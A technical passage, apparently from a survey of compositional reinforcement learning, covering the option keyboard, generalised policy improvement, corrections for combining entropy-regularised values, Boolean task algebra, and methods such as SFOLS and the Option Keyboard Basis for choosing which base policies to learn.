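The agent gets reward only from eating, and the amount depends on its current stock of each nutrient. In one scenario, a unit of nutrient 1 gives a reward of 1 while its stock is at most 10 and −1 above that. A unit of nutrient 2 gives −1 while its stock is at most 5, but 5 when the stock is between 5 and 25. The agent therefore has to accept some negative rewards from nutrient 2 before it becomes valuable. No fixed weights on the two nutrients can express this, because the same food is sometimes good and sometimes bad.

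The keyboard had one reward feature per nutrient, equal to the amount of that nutrient in the food just eaten. With two nutrients and two base options, it needed four value functions. It trained for 5 million steps, although the researchers thought less than a tenth of that would have been enough. The player could send eight commands, one for every pair of −1, 0 and 1 except (0, 0). The player learned by Q-learning, as did two comparison agents, one that chose every move itself and one that could use only the two base options.

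Which of these two did better depended heavily on the scenario, while the player with all eight commands generally matched or beat both. The same keyboard served for every scenario. Some simpler scenarios help to explain the result:

- When both nutrients were always good, the base options were enough, and players that used them quickly reached a very good level.
- When nutrient 1 was good and nutrient 2 was bad, the base option for nutrient 1 was a poor tool. It was equally happy to collect the food with both nutrients, which was worth nothing overall, and it did not avoid the food with only nutrient 2. Adding the command (1, −1) improved the final result considerably.
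- When both nutrients became harmful above some level, the player with only the base options did very badly, because all it could do was eat more. Adding any one of (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1) helped a great deal, while adding (1, 1) did not.

In the last of these scenarios, the players with a negative command only matched the agent that chose every move itself. With two nutrients, the agent could instead have learned eight separate options. The keyboard's advantage should grow with the number of nutrients, since each added nutrient triples the number of such commands, but this experiment did not test that.

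The weights can also cancel or reverse the penalties meant to make the agent end an option. After the agent eats, each reward feature is −1 for every action except "terminate". With weights (1, −1), these penalties cancel out, and with (−1, −1), they become a reward of 2 for continuing. A designer who wants every combined option to end on time therefore has to enforce this outside the weighted sum.

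### Steering a four-legged robot

The second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints in a square arena. The robot earned a reward of 1 for reaching a circular target and nothing on all other steps. Each time it reached the target, both robot and target restarted at random places. An agent that controls the joints directly may need a long run of lucky movements before it gets any reward, so it has little to learn from.

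The team trained three base options for walking in the directions 0°, 120° and 240°, each lasting eight steps. Speed in any direction is a weighted sum of speed along the arena's two axes, so each option needed only two value functions. That made six in all, instead of the nine that three reward features would normally require. A command was then a vector of two numbers pointing in the desired direction.

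One player could choose any direction, and others chose from four, six or eight evenly spaced ones. They all learned much better than a player limited to the three base options. That player still learned faster than an agent that controlled the joints directly, even counting the time needed to train the options. Players with more directions took longer to learn but did better in the end, because they had finer control.

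To find out how much the robot relied on combined options, the researchers sampled 100,000 directions and checked whether each chosen action came from a base option or a combination. Near 0°, 120° and 240°, the actions mostly came from the matching base option. Farther away, most came from combinations, as expected, since walking at 0° or 120° makes only half as much progress towards 60° as walking straight there. The robot had never trained on these intermediate directions, so this check tests composition more directly than reaching the target does, because a good player might reach the target even with crude steering.

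The researchers also compared the keyboard with adding value functions, a method that values each base option only under its own reward feature and takes the action with the highest weighted sum of these values. The next section explains why this can go wrong. GPE and GPI did better with both ordinary and entropy-regularised value functions, which include a reward for some randomness. The additive method was designed for the entropy-regularised kind, and the researchers chose the amount of regularisation that suited it best. They then ran each method for 60 simulated seconds from each of 10,000 combinations of starting state and command, and measured how far the robot moved in the requested direction. The GPI options generally moved it farther.

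### What changing weights can achieve

The two-junction example shows why a player can do better than any fixed weights. The agent can leave junction 1 with 10 units of good A or good B, or go on to junction 2 and leave with 8 units of either good or 7 of each. With one base policy for each good and equal weights, an agent using GPI leaves at junction 1 and misses the exit with 7 of each.

Now suppose a player can send new weights at each junction. For each choice, the table gives the higher of its values under the two base policies.

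| Place and weights | Leave with A | Leave with B | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1, weights (1, 1) | 10 | 10 | Go on: 8 |
| Junction 1, weights (−1, −1) | −10 | −10 | Go on: −8 |
| Junction 2, weights (−1, −1) | −8 | −8 | Leave with both: −14 |
| Junction 2, weights (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | Leave with both: 14 |

To get the agent past junction 1, the player has to send the weights (−1, −1), which mean "avoid both goods". The agent continues because, according to the stored predictions, it will end up with 8 units if it does and 10 if it doesn't. At junction 2 the player has to switch to (1, 1), and the agent takes 7 of each good.

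Other weights would work too, but only with the same signs. At junction 1, going on is worth 8 times the larger weight and the better exit is worth 10 times, so the agent goes on only if both weights are negative. If they stayed negative at junction 2, it would leave with a single good. Apart from ties, then, no fixed weights lead the agent from junction 1 to the mixed exit.

The weights sent to the keyboard therefore may not reflect the agent's goal. Someone who saw only the first command would conclude that the system was trying to avoid both goods, when it was heading for the best available mixture of them. The command works because of what the base policies would do next, which cannot be inferred from the weights alone.

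*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the user's weights from the player's. The user's weights describe the task and cannot be negative. At every step, a learned player receives them along with the current state and sends the keyboard its own weights, which can be positive or negative. If the player always passed on the user's weights unchanged, the result would be ordinary GPI.

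Changing the weights also lets the agent handle rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. Alegre and colleagues prove that, with suitable base policies, a keyboard can represent the best policy for such a reward if, in every state, the best action would also be optimal under some fixed weights. These weights can differ from state to state. They tested this in a 10-by-10 grid with two kinds of item, where the agent had to collect every item of one kind before touching the other. With weights of (1, 1), the agent collects both kinds in any convenient order, and with (1, −1) it avoids the second kind for good. A player can send (1, −1) until the first kind is gone and then (0, 1).

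The learned player solved this task. An earlier method, whose player chooses from a fixed list of weights, also solved it but took longer. A deep Q-network learning the task from scratch failed. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, so the player still needed practice to find them.

In a driving simulation from the same paper, the user's weights favoured speed and the rightmost lane. For the first ten steps, while that lane was occupied, the player's weights stayed almost constant, but the car kept switching between turning left, turning right, accelerating and idling. Someone watching only those weights would have missed most of what the car did.

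### A keyboard with learned features

In most of these experiments, people had chosen the reward features. In *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard*, Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues (2023) had the agent learn these features, along with the weights that represent each training task. Their agent saw a three-dimensional playroom through a camera and had 46 actions. It trained on 32 tasks, eight of the form "find A" and 24 of the form "place A near B".

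Learning features and successor features together is unstable. To address this, Carvalho and colleagues had the network predict a probability for each of many possible ranges of a feature's total, instead of a single number. Two earlier methods that predict single numbers did not learn the placing tasks within the available training. A version of the new network without the probabilities could do the training tasks, but failed when it had to choose actions by GPI.

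At each step in this system, the player switches each of the 32 training tasks on or off, and the keyboard adds up the learned weights of those that are on. This keeps the commands close to ones the agent has practised. Letting the player choose weights directly worked less well, perhaps because the learned weights for different tasks were very similar and filled only a small part of the weight space. Carvalho and colleagues note that their system does not really use options, since the player makes a new choice at every step.

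Each test task combined several training tasks and gave a reward only when all of them were done. For three placing tasks in a row, the system needed over 100 million fewer frames of practice than two standard transfer methods to reach similar performance. All three methods performed about equally well by 500 million frames, and none did well with four placing tasks. The learned keyboard helps the agent learn a new task faster, but the player still needs a great deal of practice. The keyboard's features also have no labels, such as "speed" or "collisions", to guide an operator.

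### Human and learned players

A person can also change the weights directly while the agent acts. AMOR, the robot-character controller with seven adjustable weights, is a single preference-conditioned policy that uses neither GPI nor options, but its weights can change at any moment. Alegre and colleagues tuned them by hand to make a two-legged robot perform a double pirouette. No constant setting worked. The weight on matching the recorded velocities had to be high at the start, so that the robot built up enough spin, and the weight on smoothness had to be higher towards the end. Finding these settings took about a day, compared with five days to train the controller once.

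The team then trained a second network to set the weights of a simulated humanoid. Its own reward was not one of the seven. It came from a discriminator, a network that tries to tell simulated movement from recorded human movement, and the player earned more when the two were hard to distinguish. Compared with equal weights, this player reduced the average error in the joint angles from 10.02 to 9.55 degrees. Its weights were often easy to interpret. Two high punches, for example, came with two peaks in the weights for following the recorded pose. But when the character had to stand still, the weight on velocity went up, which an observer could easily misread as a command to move. (The term rewards matching the recorded velocity, which was zero.)

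Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) did the same on a physical robot in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, where a Unitree Go2 carried a stack of loose boxes on a flat board without edges. They trained a policy with two weights, one for moving well and one for keeping the boxes in place. They then froze this policy and trained a second network, the weight adjuster, to set the weights every 0.08 seconds. The adjuster relies on the robot's own joint and motion readings and has no sensor on the boxes.

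In one run over a 44% slope, the weight on the boxes was about 0.95 while the robot stood still. It fell to between 0.5 and 0.7 when the robot set off on flat ground, rose to about 0.8 on the way up and reached about 0.9 on the way down. Over 80 trials on slopes and steps, the robot succeeded 68 times, compared with 54 for a policy trained with a single fixed reward.

That comparison does not separate the effect of adjusting the weights from the effect of training on many different weights. A test in simulation separates them better. The adjuster's average success rate was 69.9%, while the best fixed weights for each type of terrain and load, chosen in hindsight, reached 73.8%. The adjuster therefore came close to the best fixed weights without anyone having to search for them.

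A human player usually sends weights to express what they want from the agent. A learned player sends whatever weights have earned it the most reward, so its weights are only a means to that reward. Alegre and colleagues point out that a user could edit the weights AMOR's learned player produces. Such edits can backfire if the user reads the weights as a goal. In the two-junction example, a user who wants both goods might see (−1, −1), take it for a mistake and change it to (1, 1). The agent would then leave at the first junction with only one good, worth 5 to the user instead of 7.

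## Combining rewards compared with combining policies, values or goals

GPI turns a sum of rewards into behaviour by evaluating whole policies under that sum. Other methods combine something else, and four operations are easy to confuse:

- *Summing rewards* defines a new task. The agent still has to find a policy for it.
- *Mixing policies* combines what the base policies would do, for instance by following each of them half the time.
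- *Summing optimal values* adds up the best return available under each reward separately. The agent then picks the action with the highest total.
- *Applying logic to goals* defines a task with "and", "or" and "not", such as "collect an object that is blue and not square".

### Mixing policies

Suppose a robot has to get round a wall. It starts in front of the middle, 10 squares from either end, with enough battery for 20 steps. One policy always walks to the left end and another always walks to the right end, so either would get it there in 10 steps. If the robot instead tosses a coin at every step to choose between them, it wanders back and forth and usually fails. Reaching an end would take 100 steps on average, and the robot gets there within 20 steps only about 5% of the time.

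Averaging the movements of two policies is even worse than tossing a coin at every step to choose between them. If one policy swerves left to avoid a pillar and the other swerves right, a car that averages them drives straight into the pillar. Tossing the coin once, at the start, would work, because every movement would then come from the same policy.

Optimising the summed reward avoids this problem. If reaching either end earns 1 and later rewards count for less, the best behaviour is to choose an end and keep going. GPI also does this, because after one step to the left, the left-hand policy has the higher value and the robot continues left.

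### Why optimal values do not add up

For a fixed policy, the value of a sum of rewards is the sum of their individual values, which is why successor features work. This does not hold when each value is calculated for the best policy for its own reward, because the agent can follow only one policy at a time.

The two-junction example shows the difference. As before, the agent can take 10 units of one good at junction 1, or go on to junction 2 for 8 units of one good or 7 units of each. Each good has a weight of 0.5.

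| Choice at junction 1 | Most A obtainable | Most B obtainable | Weighted sum of the two | True best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave with A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave with B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Go on | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Go on, if the mixed exit is closed | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The sum gives going on a value of 8, as if the agent could leave junction 2 with 8 units of both goods. If the mixed exit is open, this overestimate helps, because the agent goes on and takes 7 of each, which GPI misses. If it is closed, the agent still goes on but ends up with a single good worth 4, while GPI leaves at once with 5.

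If no weight is negative, the weighted sum of the optimal values never underestimates the optimal value for the combined reward, because no policy can do better on any one reward than the best policy for that reward. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same upper limit for learning with an entropy bonus, when the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The error disappears if the discount factor is 0. *Lever* (2026) notes that values then depend only on immediate rewards, so they are easy to combine. When future rewards count, finding the exact combination involves a combinatorial search.

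### Entropy-regularised learning and the cost of disagreement

In entropy-regularised learning, the agent earns a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The temperature, α, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. If two actions have values of 2 and 1 and α is 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time. As α approaches zero, it almost always picks the better one, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

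Under this rule, averaging two value functions amounts to multiplying the two policies' probabilities for each action, taking the square root and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose a robot has a pillar straight ahead. A policy for avoiding the pillar goes left 49% of the time, right 49% and straight on 2%. A policy for reaching a target beyond the pillar and slightly to the left goes left 49% of the time, straight on 49% and right 2%. Following each policy half the time would send the robot towards the pillar in 25.5% of cases. Averaging the values reduces this to 14% and raises the probability of going left, which both policies favour, to 71%.

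Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, proved how far such an average can be from the truth. For two tasks with equal weights and α = 1,

Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C(s, a)

Q* is the optimal value for the averaged reward, and C is the solution of

C(s, a) = γE[D(s′) + max over a′ of C(s′, a′)]

D(s′) is the Rényi divergence of order ½ between the two policies in the next state. It equals −2 times the logarithm of a sum over actions, where each term is the square root of the product of the two policies' probabilities for that action. The divergence is 0 for identical policies, 0.75 for the two policies at the pillar, and infinite for policies that never choose the same action. The equation for C has the form of a Bellman equation with divergence in place of reward, so C is the largest discounted total of divergence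 that any course of action could lead to.

A second result bounds how much the agent loses by acting on the average. The bound adds up C along the path of the combined policy, so it grows quickly. If the divergence is only 0.1 in every state and γ is 0.9, C is 0.9 and the bound allows a loss of up to 8.1. This is very weak if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the agent can then collect no more than 10 in total. Haarnoja and colleagues also think the bound is likely to be quite loose. They conclude from it that more random policies should be easier to combine, because they overlap more. Two deterministic policies, by contrast, have infinite divergence unless they are identical.

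Their main test used a Sawyer robot arm. One policy stacked Lego blocks, and another avoided an obstacle while moving towards the target block. The team ran each policy ten times with the obstacle in place. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks three times. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten trials. This was a favourable case, because both policies had learned to approach the same block.

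In simulation, the team combined policies that pushed a cylinder to a given horizontal or vertical position. For all three combined targets, the final error was no larger than that of a policy trained directly on the target. The same was true of a method with deterministic policies, to which the bound does not apply. A large divergence therefore doesn't always mean failure. Neither learned method was instant, because each had to train a network to produce actions from the summed values, but this training needed no new experience.

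### Correcting the sum

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, replaced the bound with an exact correction. If one reward has weight b and the other 1 − b, then

Q*(s, a) = bQ₁(s, a) + (1 − b)Q₂(s, a) − C_b(s, a)

where C_b is the solution of

C_b(s, a) = −αγE[log Σ π₁(a′|s′)^b π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) e^(−C_b(s′, a′)/α)]

The sum runs over the next actions a′. It is large if both policies give a reasonable probability to an action that leads to little disagreement later. Suppose the robot's next action takes it to the pillar, where it makes its last decision. With equal weights, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the average overestimates the value of that action by 0.34. Haarnoja and colleagues' bound on this overestimate is 0.67.

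The agent has to learn C_b, but it can do so before the command arrives, using the same experience from which it learned the base policies. It needs a separate correction for each pair of policies, and each correction must cover every value of b. The problem becomes considerably harder with more than two rewards. GPI accepts any number of rewards but, unlike the correction, requires the agent to observe all the reward features during training.

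Hunt and colleagues compared the methods in an 8-by-8 grid. When one reward was for going left and the other for going right, GPI did well, but the agent that summed values did not settle on a direction. When the rewards were for going left and going up, summing values did well because diagonal moves served both, while GPI did not consistently use those moves. In a harder case, one corner offered each reward separately and the opposite corner offered slightly smaller amounts of both together. Agents using either method went to the wrong corner. Only the corrected sum was optimal in all three cases.

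The team then built versions of the harder case for simulated bodies. One place gave 1 under the first reward, another gave 1 under the second, and a third gave 0.75 under both. With equal weights, the third place is the best, at 0.75 against 0.5 for each of the others. A moving point and a five-jointed arm mostly missed it with GPI or summed values, but reached it with the corrected sum. A four-legged "ant" usually found it with either GPI or the corrected sum, but not with summed values alone. GPI's advantage over value addition in the option keyboard's walking robot therefore need not hold for other tasks.

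*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a similar correction for combining rewards with any function, and *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023) extends it to learning without entropy regularization. In both cases the correction is the optimal value function of a new task. An agent that has not learned it in advance must solve another full learning problem, so following the command is no longer zero-shot.

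### When composition is exact

Some problems need no correction. In a linearly solvable problem, the agent has a default way of behaving and pays a penalty for departing from it. Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this helps. Write v(s) for the best return from state s, R(s) for the reward there, λ for the strength of the penalty and z(s) for e^(v(s)/λ). Then

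z(s) = e^(R(s)/λ) × (the average z of the next states under the default behaviour)

The equation no longer includes a search for the best action, and it is linear in z. Suppose a state has a reward of −1, the default behaviour leads to exit A or exit B with equal probability, and λ is 1. Then z(s) = 0.184 × z(A) + 0.184 × z(B). If the rewards at the exits are 2 and 0, z(A) is 7.39 and z(B) is 1, so z(s) is 1.54 and the best return is 0.43. If the exit rewards change, the agent updates z(A) and z(B) and keeps the same two coefficients.

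Esterhuysen and Jonsson call the table of such coefficients the terminal representation. It gives the optimal values for any rewards at the exits, including weighted sums. In a four-room world with several goals, it transferred to new tasks better than successor features with various numbers of base policies. But only the rewards at the goals can change, because the rewards along the way are built into the coefficients. A user could not ask the robot to save more energy on its route.

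Adding the z values of two tasks gives the solution to a task whose terminal rewards are roughly the larger of the two originals, meaning "reach either goal", rather than their sum. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, proved a version of this for entropy-regularised learning with deterministic dynamics and rewards that differ only where the task ends. As the temperature falls to zero, the combined value becomes the maximum of the old values, and the weights given to the tasks stop mattering. GPI also takes a maximum, but in this special case the result is optimal. Adamczyk and colleagues later showed that the weights need not add up to one, but left open whether the result extends to random dynamics.

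Weighted sums are also exact when the whole task is a single choice. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) applies this to language models that are rewarded for a complete response and penalized for departing from an original model. Suppose the original model gives answers X and Y with equal probability. Training for helpfulness raises X to 80%, and training for brevity lowers it to 40%. If both trained models are optimal for their own rewards, multiplying their changes in the odds of X gives the best model for the sum of the two rewards, which answers X 73% of the time.

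In practice, a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and PoEM multiplies the models' probabilities for each token. This is an approximation, because it does not account for whether the models will agree later in the response. PoEM still achieved most of the improvement in reward that came from training directly on the combined reward.

### Logic over goals

Weighted sums of rewards are a poor way to express "and". *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) uses a video game in which an agent collects blue, beige or purple squares and circles. If one task rewards blue objects and another rewards squares, averaging the two gives half the reward for a blue circle, even though a blue circle is not a blue square. The Boolean task algebra instead takes the lower of the two rewards for "and" and the higher for "or".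 For "not", it swaps the high and low rewards. These operations can also express "blue or square, but not both", which no weighted sum of the two rewards can.

The same operations do not work on ordinary value functions. An agent trained to collect blue objects may learn only the value of heading for the nearest one, so if that is a circle, its value function contains no information about a blue square farther away. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use *extended* value functions, which store a separate value for every goal and include a large penalty for ending at a different one. Taking the lower of two tasks' values for each goal gives the exact optimal values for "and", and taking the higher gives them for "or".

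The proof requires that all tasks share the same deterministic dynamics and differ only in the rewards at their goals. For a full Boolean algebra, each goal must also have one of two rewards, one for wanted goals and the other for unwanted goals. The agent can then choose among goals in any logical combination, but it cannot trade speed against collisions on the way. With two suitable base tasks and four goals, it can solve all 16 possible tasks. The number of base tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of goals.

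In June 2026, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that even these base tasks are redundant. In a deterministic world, the best route to a goal is the same whether or not the user wants that goal, and only the reward at the end differs. The agent therefore needs only two extended value functions, one learned with every goal wanted and one with none wanted. For a new command, it works out which goals are wanted, then takes their values from the first function and all other values from the second. With 16 goals, this replaces six value functions with two. In grid worlds and the video game, the agent's final performance was as good as with the extra base tasks, and it needed less training in total.

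This method can fail when actions have random outcomes, because the best action may depend on the whole set of wanted goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct an example, shown here with two goals, A and B. One action leads to A and another to B, each with a penalty of 0.5. A third leads to A or B with equal probability, with a penalty of 0.125. The reward is 1 for reaching a wanted goal and 0 for reaching an unwanted one.

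| Wanted goals | Action leading to A | Action leading to B | Random action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| B only | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

For "A or B", the random action is best. But the extended values for A include a large penalty for ending at B, and those for B include one for ending at A. The random action therefore has a very low value under both, and the agent chooses another action that yields only 0.5. In the general version of this example, every non-empty set of wanted goals has its own best action. With sixteen goals there are 65,535 such actions, so no small collection of policies can cover every command.

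Ordinary randomness may do less harm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that their method stayed optimal or very close to it in tests with random dynamics. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made an agent slip in a random direction on up to half of its moves and retrained the value functions for each slip rate. Returns were close to the optimum at low slip rates and fell further below it as slipping increased. This test was milder than the example with A and B because the agent had to choose a separate "stay" action to collect a goal, and that action never failed, so slipping could delay the agent but not make it finish at the wrong goal.

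## Which policies must be learned in advance

With one policy for good A and one for good B, an agent that uses GPI with fixed weights leaves junction 1 too early and misses the exit with 7 units of each good. One more base policy would prevent this. But in a larger environment with many reward features, a designer can't easily guess which extra policies an agent will need, and each one takes another training run.

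### Convex coverage sets and corner weights

A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every allowed choice of weights. Suppose the weights in the two-junction example have to be zero or more and add up to 1, and call the policy that goes on and takes 7 units of each good the mixed policy. From junction 1, the three useful policies are worth the following:

| Weight on A | A policy (10, 0) | B policy (0, 10) | Mixed policy (7, 7) |
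|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The B policy is best up to a weight of 0.3 on A, the mixed policy from 0.3 to 0.7, and the A policy from there on. No other policy beats all three at any weights, so these three cover every command. The weights at which the best policy changes, 0.3 and 0.7, are *corner weights*. (Formally, the two extremes count as corner weights too.)

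The set leaves out policies that only tie with those already in it. At a weight of exactly 0.3, a policy that tosses a coin to choose between the B policy and the mixed policy also earns 7, but storing it would add nothing. This is why a convex coverage set can be much smaller than the often infinite collection of policies that are optimal for some weights, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out.

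Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, proved that GPI over a convex coverage set is optimal for every allowed choice of weights. This is because the set contains an optimal policy for each choice, and GPI never does worse than any policy in its set. An agent with a complete set could therefore look up the best policy and follow it without GPI, which is useful while the set is still incomplete.

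### Choosing the next policy to train

The 2022 paper's algorithm, SFOLS (successor features optimistic linear support), builds the set one policy at a time. It starts with the extreme weights, which put all the weight on a single feature. In the example, these give the A policy and the B policy. It then searches for the weights at which a new policy could help most.

The two policies tie at equal weights, where each is worth 5. Training at the extremes showed that no policy can collect more than 10 units of A or more than 10 of B, so a policy could be worth at most 10 at equal weights, by collecting 10 of each. Since the possible gain is 5, SFOLS trains a policy for equal weights and finds the mixed policy.

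The corners are now at 0.3 and 0.7. No policy can collect more than 14 units in total, because otherwise training at equal weights would have found one worth more than 7. At a weight of 0.7 on A, the best outcome these limits allow is 10 units of A and 4 of B, worth 8.2. The current best is worth 7, so the possible gain is 1.2. SFOLS trains at both corners, finds nothing worth more than 7, and stops after five training runs with three policies.

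The method only has to check corners because each policy's value changes along a straight line as the weights change. Between two neighbouring corners, the best value among the agent's policies is also a straight line, while the true optimum, the highest of the lines for all possible policies, can only bend upwards. The gap between them is therefore largest at one of the two corners, and if it is zero at both, it is zero everywhere in between. With more features, flat surfaces replace the lines and the argument is the same. The number of training runs grows at most in proportion to the number of policies in the finished set plus the number of its corner weights. If each run finds only a nearly optimal policy, the finished set is nearly optimal to the same degree.

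Alegre and colleagues first tested SFOLS in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. After three training runs, GPI over the three policies already reproduced every outcome in the convex coverage set. They also tested it on a simulated arm with four features, each measuring its closeness to one of four targets. SFOLS solved this problem with five policies, while two other ways of choosing the next task still fell short after three times as many. One picked weights at random. The other always trained for the weights on which the current policies did worst, and stopped once that worst case no longer improved, even though the agent could still have done better under other weights.

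### How large the set can become

Suppose a robot passes ten shelves, each holding one item of a different kind, and can take or leave each item. If weights can be negative, each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible collections is the single best one for a command that puts positive weights on the items in it and negative weights on the rest. Yang (2026) uses an example of this kind in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* to show that the number of policies needed can grow exponentially, and proves that a complete library needs one policy for every outcome that is uniquely best under some weights. Randomised policies do not reduce this number.

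Requiring weights of zero or more doesn't prevent this growth. With ten features that count items taken, the robot would then always take everything. But a designer who wants to be able to tell the robot to leave items behind would add ten more features that count those items, and the robot would again need 1,024 policies. Using only a few features doesn't prevent the growth either. Yang notes that in some route-planning problems with only two features, the number of policies grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the map.

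GPI does not need a complete library, however. At each shelf, taking the item changes the value by that item's weight and has no effect on what the robot can do later. The base policy's behaviour at the remaining shelves adds the same amount to the value of both choices, so GPI takes the item exactly when its weight is positive. GPI can therefore produce the best behaviour for all 1,024 kinds of command from a single base policy, even one that never takes anything. The number of policies an agent has to learn depends on which behaviours GPI or a keyboard can produce from them, and it can be far smaller than the number of different best behaviours.

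### One policy for each independent feature

Alver and Precup identified a class of problems in which the base needs only one policy per feature. In these problems the features are independent, which means that from any starting point, the agent can collect everything that counts towards one feature without triggering any other. The designer trains each policy with a positive weight on its own feature and negative weights on all the others. If actions have no random outcomes and later rewards count as much as early ones, GPI over these policies achieves the highest possible total reward for every choice of weights.

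A test of this used a 10-by-10 grid with five items of each of two types. Policies trained on weights in the directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1) did well on all 17 test commands. Policies trained on (1, 0) and (0, 1), the more usual choice, failed when one type was wanted and the other unwanted, much as the base options for nutrients did in the foraging world. Results did not change when up to three more policies were added to the first pair.

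These conditions exclude many tasks. Without discounting, an agent scores the same whether it takes a long route or a short one. Alegre and colleagues found that a base of this kind performed poorly in a four-room test with discounting, and they believe discounting was the reason. Tasks with random dynamics don't meet the definition, because a slip can make the agent pick up the wrong item. The two-junction example doesn't meet it either, because taking one exit closes all the others. Policies trained on (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would each yield 10 units of a single good there, and GPI would again miss the mixed exit.

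### The Option Keyboard Basis

At NeurIPS 2025, Alegre and colleagues presented a method without these conditions, the Option Keyboard Basis (OKB). It relies on a learned player that turns the user's weights into keyboard weights. Since a player can get more out of the same base policies than fixed weights can, the agent should need fewer of them. The algorithm alternates between training the player and adding base policies:

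1. Train one base policy for some initial weights, for example equal ones.
2. Train the player on the corner weights of the outcomes that the keyboard can currently produce. Each round of training can produce new outcomes and so new corners, and the step repeats until no new corners appear.
3. At every corner weight, test whether the keyboard can express an optimal policy.
4. If it fails at any of them, train a base policy for one of those weights, drop any policies that have become redundant, and return to step 2. If it passes everywhere, stop.

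The test in step 3 has to work when the optimal policy is unknown. Alegre and colleagues use the *advantage* of an action, which is the value of taking that action once and then returning control to the player, minus the value of letting the player continue. Suppose the player has learned to use the keyboard as well as possible. If some action still has a positive advantage, no keyboard weights can produce it, because the player would otherwise have chosen it. If no action has a positive advantage in any state, no single change would help, and the behaviour is already optimal.

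A small change to the two junctions illustrates the test. Suppose junction 1 also has an exit through which the agent leaves with nothing, and the agent knows only the A policy and the B policy. Sending (−1, −1) no longer gets the agent past junction 1, because it now avoids both goods by leaving. Apart from ties, no keyboard weights make it go on. Under equal user weights, the player can earn at most 5, but it would earn 7 if the agent went on once and the player then took over at junction 2. Because going on has an advantage of 2, the algorithm trains a new base policy for equal weights, which is the mixed policy.

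If it had started with equal weights, it would have needed only the mixed policy, instead of the three policies in the convex coverage set. The exits with 10 units of one good are a single step from junction 1, so the mixed policy's successor features already include them, and the keyboard takes the exit with A or B whenever the weights favour it.

The paper's main theorem is that the finished keyboard is optimal for all non-negative user weights that sum to 1, and that it has no more base policies than the convex coverage set. The two sets of policies are the same size only if no command can be carried out by combining policies for other commands, as when each command requires the agent to go down a separate corridor. The theorem does not rule out a smaller set that would also work, despite the word "optimal" in the paper's title.

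The proof assumes that every newly trained base policy is exactly optimal for its weights, and that the player's training finds an optimal policy for a training command whenever the base policies can express one. Neither is guaranteed with neural networks. In practice, the test also relies on the player's value estimates at a sample of stored experiences, so an estimation error can look like a missing action or hide one. The experiments also cut step 2 short after five rounds.

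The player has to be trained beforehand, which offsets part of the training saved on base policies. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws user weights from its list of corner weights, and the player tries out keyboard weights and learns from the resulting features. Afterwards, the agent can act on new user weights at once, so the command is zero-shot in the usual sense. But because the player is a network trained on many different user weights, the system resembles a preference-conditioned policy, except that its output goes through a keyboard.

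To account for the player's training, the experiments gave each method the same amount of experience per round. OKB used half of its share to train the player, while SFOLS used all of its share to train base policies. The comparisons cover 15 runs per method.

- **Minecart.** A cart collects two kinds of ore and tries to save fuel, which gives three features. OKB came close to the best possible return with only two or three base policies and did better than SFOLS.
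- **Highway.** The three features are speed, driving in the rightmost lane and a penalty for turning. OKB again did best. A version that chose the weights for new base policies at random had done well in Minecart but fell behind here, so the choice of weights mattered.
- **FetchPickAndPlace.** A robot arm moves a block on a table, and each feature measures how close the block is to one target. Alegre and colleagues ran this with two, four, six and eight targets. OKB's lead over SFOLS grew with the number of targets, while its lead over the version with random choices shrank. They explain the second result by the keyboard's greater range when there are more features.

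The geometry of the block task may explain part of the growing lead. With two targets, the best resting place for the block is always the target with the larger weight, so there is little to combine. With more targets, the best place can be anywhere between them, and a list of stored policies covers those positions poorly. In the paper's experiments, OKB's total computing time was also similar to that of the other methods or lower, since the agent has fewer policies to learn and evaluate.

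### Compromises that fixed weights never select

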